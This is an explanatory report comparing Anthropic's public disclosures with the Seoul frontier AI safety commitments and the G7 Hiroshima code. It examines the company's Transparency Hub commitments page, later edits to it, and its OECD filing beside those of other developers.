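# How Anthropic reports on the Seoul AI safety commitments and the G7 Hiroshima code of conduct

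## What the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code ask companies to disclose

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude family of models. It has promised to follow two sets of voluntary international rules for developers of advanced AI. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) date from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published the International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems (the Hiroshima code) in October 2023. No regulator can fine a company for ignoring either one. Both depend on companies disclosing how they handle the risks of their models, so that outsiders can compare their conduct with their promises. Anthropic accounts for both mainly on the voluntary commitments page of its Transparency Hub, the part of its website where it also publishes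 model summaries and enforcement figures.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, that 16 companies had agreed to the commitments. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists nine American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government has updated the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), once, on 7 February 2025, to add more names. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them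 as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to 20.

The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three intended outcomes. Paragraphs I to V cover identifying, assessing and managing risk, paragraph VI covers accountability inside the company, and paragraphs VII and VIII cover openness to outsiders.

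In paragraph I, companies commit to assessing a model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. In paragraph II, they commit to setting out thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They must check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is. They must also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. A company may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether the model has crossed it.

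One threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR, a research nonprofit that works on the safety of frontier models, quotes it in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Seoul text contains no such threshold. Each company sets its own, though it should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate.

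Under paragraphs III and IV, companies describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds, and what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. A company tests a model and estimates the risk that would remain with its safeguards in place. It continues to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that this residual risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

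Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed this promise in the press release and added that regulation would have to accompany it. Each company sets the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so the promise to stop constrains it only to the extent that it makes those judgments honestly and competently. Not every signatory that later published a policy included the promise. Of the 12 policies METR compared in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

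In paragraph V, companies promise to keep investing in this work, and in paragraph VI they promise to assign staff, responsibilities and resources to it. Paragraph VII sets out the general duty to report, under which companies will provide "public transparency" on how they carry out paragraphs I to VI. They may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should share more detail with their home governments and other trusted actors. In paragraph VIII, they agree to explain how outsiders help assess the risks of their models, whether their safety policy is adequate, and whether they follow it. Because the wording is "how, if at all", a company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so.

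### The safety framework and the system card

The commitments set a deadline for one document, a "safety framework focused on severe risks". The companies agreed to publish it before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to demonstrate how they had met the commitments. The four late signatories joined only days before that summit.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in its second update, says these frameworks usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour by models. Most also cover how the company protects model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

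Anthropic already had such a document, having released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why the company has since rewritten the policy. According to that explanation, the versions in force until early 2026 committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did.

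The opening of the Seoul text also contains a list of good practices, which the companies "affirm their commitment to implement". They are to:

- carry out internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses;
- work toward sharing information;
- invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insider threats, to protect unreleased model weights;
- give outsiders incentives to find and report flaws;
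- help users to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- publicly report what their models can do, where they fall short and what they are and are not suitable for;
- prioritise research on the risks to society;
- build AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges.

The transparency duty in paragraph VII covers only paragraphs I to VI, which don't include the good practices. A company has therefore promised to invest in insider-threat safeguards, for instance, but has not clearly promised to report on that investment. The exception is the practice of reporting on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Developers mostly do this through system cards, which they publish with new models to describe the models' abilities, limits and safety test results. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the company publishes a card with each major model release. Each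 card covers one model at the time of its release, unlike a safety framework, which covers a company's whole approach and may stay in force for a year.

### Room to change, and nobody to check

Because the science is young, the signatories reserved the right to change their approach to any of the three outcomes. When they do, they must tell the public and give their reasons. The clause covers approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which on a plain reading includes the thresholds and the procedure for stopping. The text does not make clear whether a company could use the clause to abandon its promise to stop, or only to find another way of keeping it. The question became practical when Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026.

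The governments that announced the commitments provided no reporting form, named no office to receive the frameworks, and assigned nobody to judge them. Outside groups do some of this work. For example, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* indexes the published frameworks and lists the signatories that have none. There were six such companies when METR last updated it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the nonprofit SaferAI. The scores were low, which they considered natural for such a young field. They also found the commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would decide, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. An official checker, if one existed, would have the same problem.

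### The Hiroshima code and its 11 actions

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and published the code on 30 October, the date on the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is guidance, worded mostly with "should" and "are encouraged to". Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups may endorse it. Its core is a list of 11 actions, nearly all of which have a counterpart in the Seoul commitments.

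| Action in the Hiroshima code | Nearest passage in the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across a system's life, with internal and independent testing | Paragraphs I to III; red-teaming |
| 2. Find and address vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release | Incentives for outsiders to report flaws |
| 3. Publicly report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | The same, among the good practices |
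| 4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments and researchers | Information sharing |
| 5. Adopt and disclose governance and risk management policies, including privacy policies | The safety framework; paragraph VI |
| 6. Invest in physical, cyber and insider-threat security | Paragraph III; security for model weights |
| 7. Develop ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks | The same, for audio and images |
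| 8. Prioritise research on societal, safety and security risks | Research on risks to society |
| 9. Develop AI for the world's greatest challenges, such as climate and health | The same, among the good practices |
| 10. Help to develop and adopt international technical standards | Paragraph V |
| 11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | None |

The Hiroshima code is broader than the Seoul commitments. Under action 1, the G7 listed seven kinds of risk for developers to consider in testing. Some are severe dangers familiar from safety frameworks, such as help with weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. Others are more ordinary harms, such as discrimination, disinformation and breaches of privacy. Under action 3, which is more detailed than its Seoul counterpart, developers should publish a report on every significant new release. The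 report, which could be a thorough system card, should include details of their safety evaluations, the results of red-teaming and an assessment of effects such as bias.

The code has no equivalent of paragraphs II and IV. Its preamble prohibits developing or deploying systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but developers need not define "substantial", set a risk threshold in advance or commit to a procedure for when a model reaches it.

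### The OECD questionnaire

The G7 also promised in the code to develop tools for monitoring it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, it gave the task to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. That July the OECD (2024) announced a trial of a draft questionnaire built on the code's 11 actions. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part. The OECD kept their answers confidential, but *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) summarises their feedback on the questionnaire. Fourteen wanted repetitive questions merged, nine wanted explanations of terms such as "advanced AI systems" and "unreasonable risks", and six wanted closer alignment with other voluntary schemes, such as the Seoul commitments, to make the form easier to fill in.

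Version 1 of the questionnaire came out on 7 February 2025. The OECD (2025) named 13 companies that had already pledged to complete it, including Anthropic, and invited first reports by 15 April. It replaced this version with a shorter one in May 2026.

The form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 lettered questions in seven sections:

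- risk identification and evaluation (8 questions);
- risk management and information security (8);
- transparency reporting on advanced AI systems (5);
- organisational governance, incident management and transparency (8);
- content authentication and provenance (2);
- research and investment in safety and in reducing societal risks (4);
- advancing human and global interests (4).

All but one of the 39 questions are open, with a blank box for the answer. The other is a yes-or-no question on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. Several questions have multiple parts. The one on information security has five, ranging from access to model weights to insider threat detection programmes. Many take the form "does your organization do this, and if so how?", so a company that does not can answer "no" without explaining further. No question requires a test result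 or any other measurement.

At the end, the company ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and there is little other assurance that they are. According to Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), a summary by lawyers at the firm Covington, OECD staff check that a company has answered every question and that the links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. According to the disclaimer beside the published filings, the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them. Companies that file appear on a public list under the code's brand, but the OECD does not endorse their practices or certify that they comply with the code by listing them.

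The OECD does have one sanction. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* allows it to remove an organisation from the list for failing to file for over a year, knowingly giving inaccurate information, or acting inconsistently with its own filing. Nobody is assigned to compare filings with conduct, so removal on either of the last two grounds would presumably depend on a journalist, researcher or whistleblower reporting the problem.

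Filers range from Microsoft and Google to a preparatory school in South Korea. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, an OECD blog post on the first round, acknowledges that the broad definition of advanced AI sometimes limits comparison between reports. It also says that participants strongly objected to any ranking of the answers.

Readers have different ways to check whether a company has kept its word under Seoul and Hiroshima. The Seoul commitments have 20 signatories and a deadline, the Paris summit. Anyone can look up whether a signatory had published a framework by then, and whether it contains thresholds and a promise to stop. But each company organises its framework differently, and there is no common set of questions to show what it has left out. Under the Hiroshima code, companies answer the same questions, and the OECD posts the dated answers on one site. None of those questions is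 about the level of risk at which a company would halt a model, so a Seoul signatory can complete the form without mentioning the most serious promise it made in Seoul.

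## Anthropic's commitments page and the Seoul deadline, November 2024 to 2025

Anthropic began to report on its pledges in one place about three months before the Paris summit. MLex reported on 26 November 2024 that the company had "quietly published" a list of 72 promises from the previous 16 months (Swift, 2024, *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*). That period goes back to July 2023, when Anthropic and other developers made pledges to the Biden administration. Anthropic asked other AI companies for feedback on the page, and its policy chief said the page could be the start of an industry standard.

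The rest of the Transparency Hub followed in early 2025. Plushcap, a website that tracks companies' blog posts, dates the launch announcement to 27 February. Anthropic (2025) put the same date on the hub's first page of enforcement figures, which reports that the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024.

### How the page works

Anthropic organises the commitments page by theme, not by pledge, because the pledges overlap so much. In the first archived version, Anthropic (2024) used four general themes: risk assessment and mitigation, security and privacy, public awareness, and societal impact. Under each theme are short descriptions of what the company does, for example to test models or protect personal data. Each description ends with a line headed "Related Commitments", which names the pledges it relates to. A fifth part covers sexual abuse images, elections and terrorist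 content, which have pledges of their own. At the bottom is a list of all eight pledges:

- the Hiroshima code;
- the Seoul commitments;
- the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a separate document with a similar name;
- the White House's voluntary commitments on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, from July 2023;
- the Munich accord on AI and elections;
- Thorn's Safety by Design, on preventing child sexual abuse;
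- the White House's commitments on image-based sexual abuse;
- the Christchurch Call, on terrorist and violent extremist content.

This saves Anthropic from describing the same test several times and makes the page readable. It is less helpful for checking a particular pledge, because each label names a whole pledge, not a paragraph within it. A reader can see that a passage relates to the Seoul commitments, but not which of the eight paragraphs it is meant to fulfil or whether Anthropic has left any out.

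The first archived version of the page has 19 "Related Commitments" lines. The Hiroshima code appears in twelve of them, the Seoul AI Business Pledge in ten and the Seoul commitments in five. The 2023 White House commitments appear in none, although they are fourth on the page's list of commitments. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported a finding by the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, that Anthropic had deleted the White House commitments from its site. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still intended to honour them. The 28 August 2025 version of the page listed them, still without a passage showing how Anthropic was meeting them.

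The date on the first archived version is unreliable. Anthropic labelled it 19 November 2024, but the text mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude at work. On the current page, Anthropic (2026) says the Index launched in February 2025. The archived text also mentions a certificate for Anthropic's AI management system, which the company announced on 13 January 2025, according to Plushcap's list. Somebody evidently edited the page without changing the date. The archived version therefore shows what the page contained after the Index launched, which may not be what Swift saw in November.

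### The page beside the Seoul text

The table below compares the first archived version with the eight numbered paragraphs of the Seoul text and its eight good practices. The last column shows whether the main passage on each subject has the Seoul label.

| Seoul promise | What Anthropic wrote on the page | Seoul label |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Nine techniques it "may employ", including tests before release and at set intervals | Yes |
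| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Thresholds exist for two areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and autonomous AI research | Yes |
| III. Describe the safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds | Models that reach a threshold will get additional security and deployment safeguards | Yes |
| IV. Explain what happens at a threshold, and stop if no safeguard is enough | The same sentence on additional safeguards; nothing about stopping | Yes |
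| V. Keep investing in this work | Research on emerging risks; an initiative to fund outside evaluations | Yes |
| VI. Assign staff, responsibilities and resources | Nothing on who is responsible for the RSP | None |
| VII. Be open with the public, and share more with governments | Model cards, the RSP and research are public; British and American government institutes test models | Yes |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders are involved | Three outside testers, by name | Yes |
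| Red-teaming | Internal and external | Yes |
| Information sharing | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body; work with governments and academics | Yes |
| Cybersecurity and insider threats | Six security practices | No |
| Incentives to report flaws | Two private bug bounty programmes, a disclosure policy and an email address | No |
| Helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Claude produces only text | No |
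| Reporting capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Model cards, the usage policy and user guides | Yes |
| Research on risks to society | Studies of elections, discrimination and economic effects | No |
| Help with the world's greatest challenges | Customers' work on education, energy use and cancer drugs | No |

Anthropic deals with paragraph I on the page itself, though only in outline. It introduces the nine techniques as examples of what it "may employ", so a reader cannot tell which of them it used on a given model. It also covers most of the good practices there, some more fully than others. Under the title "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards", it lists six practices, but none of them mentions insider threats. The nearest thing to a safeguard against insiders is in the next passage, where Anthropic writes that it protects models with "two-party controls", which normally means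 that no employee can get access alone.

For paragraphs II to IV, the page does little more than refer readers to the RSP. It names the areas in which Anthropic has thresholds, but only the policy explains how capable a model must be to cross one. The page's most important omission is Anthropic's promise to halt both development and deployment under certain conditions, which METR found in version 2.2 of the RSP.

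The first archived version of the page does not clearly address paragraph VI, although METR found accountability measures in all 12 policies it compared, including the RSP. By August 2025 Anthropic had added a description of three channels for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous one for reporting possible breaches of the RSP. This description is the closest the page comes to addressing paragraph VI, but Anthropic labelled it as relevant only to the Hiroshima code.

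Anthropic answers only the part of paragraph VIII about testing models. It names the British and American AI safety institutes and METR as testers, but does not say which models they tested or when. It mentions no outsider who assesses the RSP or checks that the company follows it. The management certificate comes closest, but it covers the company's general system for managing AI, although Anthropic presents it as independent validation of its "risk frameworks".

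Five of the eight good practices have no Seoul label on their main passage, although Anthropic wrote something about each. Perhaps Anthropic used the label only for passages that correspond to the numbered paragraphs, since the duty to report in paragraph VII does not cover the good practices. But that would not explain why the security passage has no label, since paragraph III also covers security. Anyone who used the labels to find Anthropic's answers on Seoul would have underestimated how much it had disclosed.

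Anthropic also contradicted itself about model cards, which it later called system cards. In the first archived version of the page, it promised a card or an addendum "with each new model release" in one passage, but wrote in another that it publishes a card only with each new model family. By August 2025 it had dropped the broader promise.

### The word "intolerable"

In paragraph II of the Seoul text, "intolerable" describes risks beyond a threshold. Anthropic used the same word to explain its own thresholds in the first archived version, writing that models with such capabilities "would present intolerable levels of risk" if stored under its then-current safeguards. This indicates that Anthropic meant its thresholds to be thresholds in the Seoul sense.

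Anthropic (2025) dropped the sentence from the version of 28 August. The thresholds now "correspond to different levels of required security and deployment measures". They still determine what Anthropic must do, but the page no longer describes how bad the consequences would be if Anthropic failed to do it.

The policy behind the page had not softened in the same way. The summary of version 2.2 of the RSP, which METR quotes, still described Anthropic's safeguards as "intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels". The edit may have an innocent explanation, since a sentence about "current safeguards" goes out of date as soon as a company strengthens them, but Anthropic could have updated the sentence and kept the word. The passage also mattered beyond the page because Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), its first OECD filing, referred readers to it for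 the company's definition of risk.

### Who met the deadline

Anthropic already met the Paris summit deadline, having published its RSP 17 months earlier, but most of the other signatories still had to write a framework. By December 2025, METR listed published frameworks from 12 of the 20: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The remaining six had no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. They include all three Chinese signatories and the only French one.

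METR checked each published framework for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine, while Amazon's has eight and Cohere's has four. METR recorded only whether an element was present, and it cautions that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance.

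The Midas Project did try to judge substance with its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which covers the original 16 signatories and takes 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit, as the deadline. In a press release nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the 16 had failed to fulfil every component of the promise, among them Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The release does not name the six. They may be the original signatories that had no framework for severe risks on METR's later list, since there were also six of those if one counts IBM and Samsung.

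The tracker's author graded the quality of each policy as written and, where there was evidence, how well the company had carried it out. The author called the grades one opinionated view and advised readers not to take them too seriously, which is sensible advice for letter grades from a single campaigning organisation. The more useful finding is that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at every company, including those with the best grades.

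Some companies also attached conditions to their frameworks. Meta's promised to protect its models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The Seoul text contains neither condition. A company could therefore count as having met the deadline by publishing a framework on time, even if the framework promised less than the company had in Seoul.

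Anthropic has since come first in another watchdog's ranking, though with only a C+. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C in the same July 2026 ranking, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### The complaint against Google

The best-known accusation that a company had broken its Seoul promises concerned Google, and it had to do with a single model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) described this as going back on promises Google had made at the White House and at an international summit. A timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* sets out what followed:

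- On 3 April a Google executive told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental".
- On 9 April Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release, but did not answer questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had taken part.
- On 16 April Google published a short model card with no mention of outside testing.
- On 28 April it added that "third party external testers" had been involved, without naming them.

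On 29 August the activist group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Sixty British parliamentarians signed it, and the online version now has 63 signatories, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and cited paragraph VIII. They asked Google to accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it.

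Google denied the charge. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that a spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models undergo checks "by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". Google told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had given the model to the UK institute only after releasing it on 25 March.

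PauseAI's complaint against Google is stronger on paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments than on paragraph I. The commitments set a deadline for the safety framework but none for a report on an individual model, so the late model card was not clearly a breach. The late access for the UK institute was not clearly a breach either, because companies promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". PauseAI itself claims only that Google violated the spirit of paragraph I. Under paragraph VIII, Google had promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, were involved, but for months it did not, even when journalists asked. It gave that explanation only in August, in reply to a magazine.

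Other companies besides Google also published late or not at all. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and the safety report 22 days later. It declined to write a report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model". When TIME's article appeared, xAI had still published no report on Grok 4, which came out in July. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

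Anthropic's commitments page would not have satisfied the letter's signatories either. In the version of 28 August, one day before the letter, Anthropic wrote that it had "worked with a variety of independent organizations" and named the UK institute, its American counterpart and METR, but it did not link any of them to a particular model or date. Readers would have had to look for that information in each model's system card.

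Miller concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that Britain needed regulation. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since taken up several of the same problems. Its *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists ten gaps to close, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models and gaps in the independent verification of safety claims and in safety evidence before release.

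## Anthropic's first OECD filing, April 2025, beside those of other companies

The commitments page does not match Anthropic's disclosures to particular promises. The OECD questionnaire could have filled that gap with its 39 specific questions. Anthropic filed on 15 April 2025, the deadline for the first round, and answered nearly every question by sending the reader back to its Transparency Hub. (The date comes from the OECD's register. A PDF copy of the filing, Anthropic (2025), has 22 April.)

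### What the 39 answers contain

Anthropic refers the reader to the hub in 36 of the 39 answers. Of these, 32 point to the commitments page, three to the hub's summaries of individual models, and one to the hub as a whole. A typical answer names a passage, such as "Post-Deployment Monitoring", and the theme it comes under. Most of the links open the commitments page, not the passage, so the reader has to find the passage by its title.

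The three answers that do not mention the hub concern incident reports, staff training and telling users that they are talking to an AI. Anthropic answered the question on incident reports, the form's only yes-or-no question, with just "yes". OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also answered "yes". Anthropic wrote that all staff learn about security and privacy when they join and every year after, and that new employees learn about the RSP. For telling users, it listed reminders at sign-up, disclaimers in its terms of service, notices during conversations that Claude can make mistakes, and guidance for developers. This is the easiest answer in the filing to check, since anyone can open an account and look.

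Four of the other 36 answers contain something besides directions to other pages:

- **System cards.** Anthropic wrote that it publishes a card or an addendum "with each model release", and that its public documents include every kind of information the OECD had listed, from red-teaming results to risks to human rights.
- **Governance.** It cited its status as a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purposes include a public benefit as well as profit.
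- **Incidents.** It had signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability.
- **The UN's development goals.** It mentioned Constitutional AI, its method of training models on a written set of principles.

The answer on incidents is the most informative of these, and Google's and Microsoft's filings support it, since both companies reported signing the same agreement. The governance answer is weaker because the company's legal form does not show how risk management fits into its governance or when its policies change, which is what the OECD had asked. In answer to the same question, OpenAI named a safety committee of its board, and Google named the internal council that reviews its models. The answer on development goals hardly addresses the OECD's question of whether Anthropic gives priority to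 projects that support them.

### Four questions, five companies

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the Brookings Institution with the Center for Democracy and Technology, lists the length of every filing examined. Counting the questions, Anthropic's filing is 10 pages long, Amazon's 23, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. The only shorter filing was a nine-page report from a very small German consultancy.

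The table compares what the companies disclosed on four subjects in reply to the same questions. This is a better test of quality than the length of their answers. Microsoft, for example, began its first answer with several paragraphs of general remarks, one of which appears twice. OpenAI and Microsoft filed on the same day as Anthropic, Google three days later and Amazon on 31 October.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
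|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying risks | Link to the commitments page | "High" and "Critical" capability levels; eight broader areas of concern | A general list of risks; capability levels for misuse and for deceptive models | Three high-risk capabilities, with definitions; a promise to pause | Capability thresholds; reference to its safety framework |
| Red-teaming | Link to the commitments page | Over 100 outside testers for one model; four named organisations | Two internal teams; public hacking events | An internal team independent of product teams; a free testing tool | Internal and outside testers; reference to a report on one model |
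| Copyright | Links to model summaries and a system card | Filters on training data and outputs; opt-outs for websites | Opt-outs for websites | Filters on outputs; legal cover for customers; opt-outs for websites | Legal cover for customers |
| Security of model weights | Link to the commitments page | Access by role; an insider threat team; yearly outside audits | Central security teams; an insider threat team | Encryption; limited access; an insider threat team | One general sentence; reference to its safety framework |

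Microsoft gave the most useful answer on classifying risks. Its three high-risk capabilities are significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, significant help with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and expert-level autonomous work, including AI research. Microsoft wrote that it "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, a promise the OECD does not ask for. OpenAI came close, writing that a model with "Critical" capabilities needs sufficient safeguards before the company can develop it further. Anthropic's RSP contained a promise like Microsoft's in 2025, but its filing did not mention it, though one sentence would have been enough. Anyone who compared only the filings would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had made no such promise.

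On red-teaming, OpenAI wrote that METR had tested its o1 model for autonomy and Apollo Research had tested it for scheming, and linked to the system card with the findings. Amazon named METR and the firm Nemesys Insights as testers of its Nova Premier model. Anthropic linked to a passage that names three outside testers but not the models they tested.

Google said less about outside testers. It wrote that "domain experts and a government body" had tested Gemini 1.5, an older model, but did not name them. Nine days earlier, it had not answered Fortune's questions about whether the UK institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

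In their answers on copyright, OpenAI described how it tries to protect authors, while Amazon described how it protects customers. OpenAI said it removes websites known for pirated material from its training data, lets site owners opt out, and trains its models to refuse requests to recite copyrighted text. Amazon said it covers customers' costs if someone sues them over a model's output. It cited the contract clause that promises this, but an author cannot learn from it whether Amazon has trained on their book. Microsoft offers its customers similar protection. It also stated its legal position, that copyright law gives rightsholders no basis for preventing AI training on works that are publicly available or that a company has otherwise accessed legally. Many authors would dispute that position, but Microsoft stated it clearly. Anthropic referred readers to the system card for Claude 3.7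 Sonnet, which concerns a specific model.

Part of the security question is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all wrote that they have a team for this. Anthropic referred readers to the passage titled "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards", whose list of practices does not mention insiders. Amazon did not answer directly either. It praised its own security in one sentence and referred readers to its safety framework for the rest.

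Outsiders cannot check most of the companies' security claims. For example, nobody outside Microsoft can easily confirm that it encrypts its model weights. A specific claim is still useful, because an employee, an auditor or a court may one day be able to compare it with the facts. The OECD can now remove a company from its public list for acting inconsistently with its filing. Anthropic's filing contains few statements that its actions could contradict, unless the OECD counts the linked page as part of the filing. In that case, the OECD would also have to decide which version of the page to use.

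### What happens to an answer when the page changes

Anthropic answered the privacy question by referring readers to a passage called "Protections for Personal Data" and to its Privacy Center, so the answer depends on which version of the passage they read. In the version dated 23 July 2026, Anthropic wrote that customers "can choose to opt-out of model training through their account settings". This implies that it may train on the data of customers who don't opt out.

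A company could instead train on customers' data only with their consent. The difference matters to anyone who types something private into a chatbot, but readers cannot tell from the filing which policy Anthropic had in April 2025, because the link in it now leads to the 2026 policy. Amazon wrote in its filing that it does not train models on what customers enter through Bedrock, its service for renting access to models. Readers will still be able to find that policy there if Amazon later changes it.

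Archived versions of the page show that such changes happen. The OECD first asks how a company defines risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Anthropic answered with a link to its passage on identifying risks, and by 28 August it had removed the word "intolerable" from that passage. Its answer on unreasonable risk had therefore probably changed within five months, although nobody had edited the filing.

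By July 2026 Anthropic had also renamed the passage on insider threats "Cybersecurity Safeguards", so readers can no longer find it under the title given in the filing.

There is a reasonable case for links. Anthropic uses the same page to account for many overlapping pledges, and copying its text into every form would create several versions to keep up to date, some of which would eventually contradict each other. This has already happened with the filing, which still promises a card with each model release, although Anthropic had dropped that promise from the page by August 2025. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that collecting information in one lasting place is an established practice, and that companies may do it because they report under several schemes at once. A link also takes readers to current information, which a customer choosing a model probably wants.

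But the OECD form is supposed to be a dated record, so going out of date is not a defect. The contradiction over system cards is useful because it shows readers that Anthropic narrowed its promise. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the form, even if they have to copy and paste, and briefly explain what any link contains. Anthropic could have done this easily, since it had already written the text. It could also have linked to a fixed copy of the page. Readers can look for archived versions, but the first one has an unreliable date, and the links in the filing lead to the live page.

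### What the two studies of the filings found

The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025), examined filings from 20 organisations. The OECD's summary of the findings is mostly positive. Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards, and larger technology firms have more advanced evaluation methods. Cooperation with governments and universities is common, while work with civil society is less developed. Watermarks and similar tools for marking AI-generated content are still rare outside the larger firms. Several organisations said that preparing the filing had the unexpected benefit of making their technical, legal and executive staff agree on who was responsible for what.

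The filings are the companies' own unverified descriptions of their work, so they cannot by themselves support the conclusion in the OECD (2025) press release that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The analysis can, however, show which practices companies consider worth reporting.

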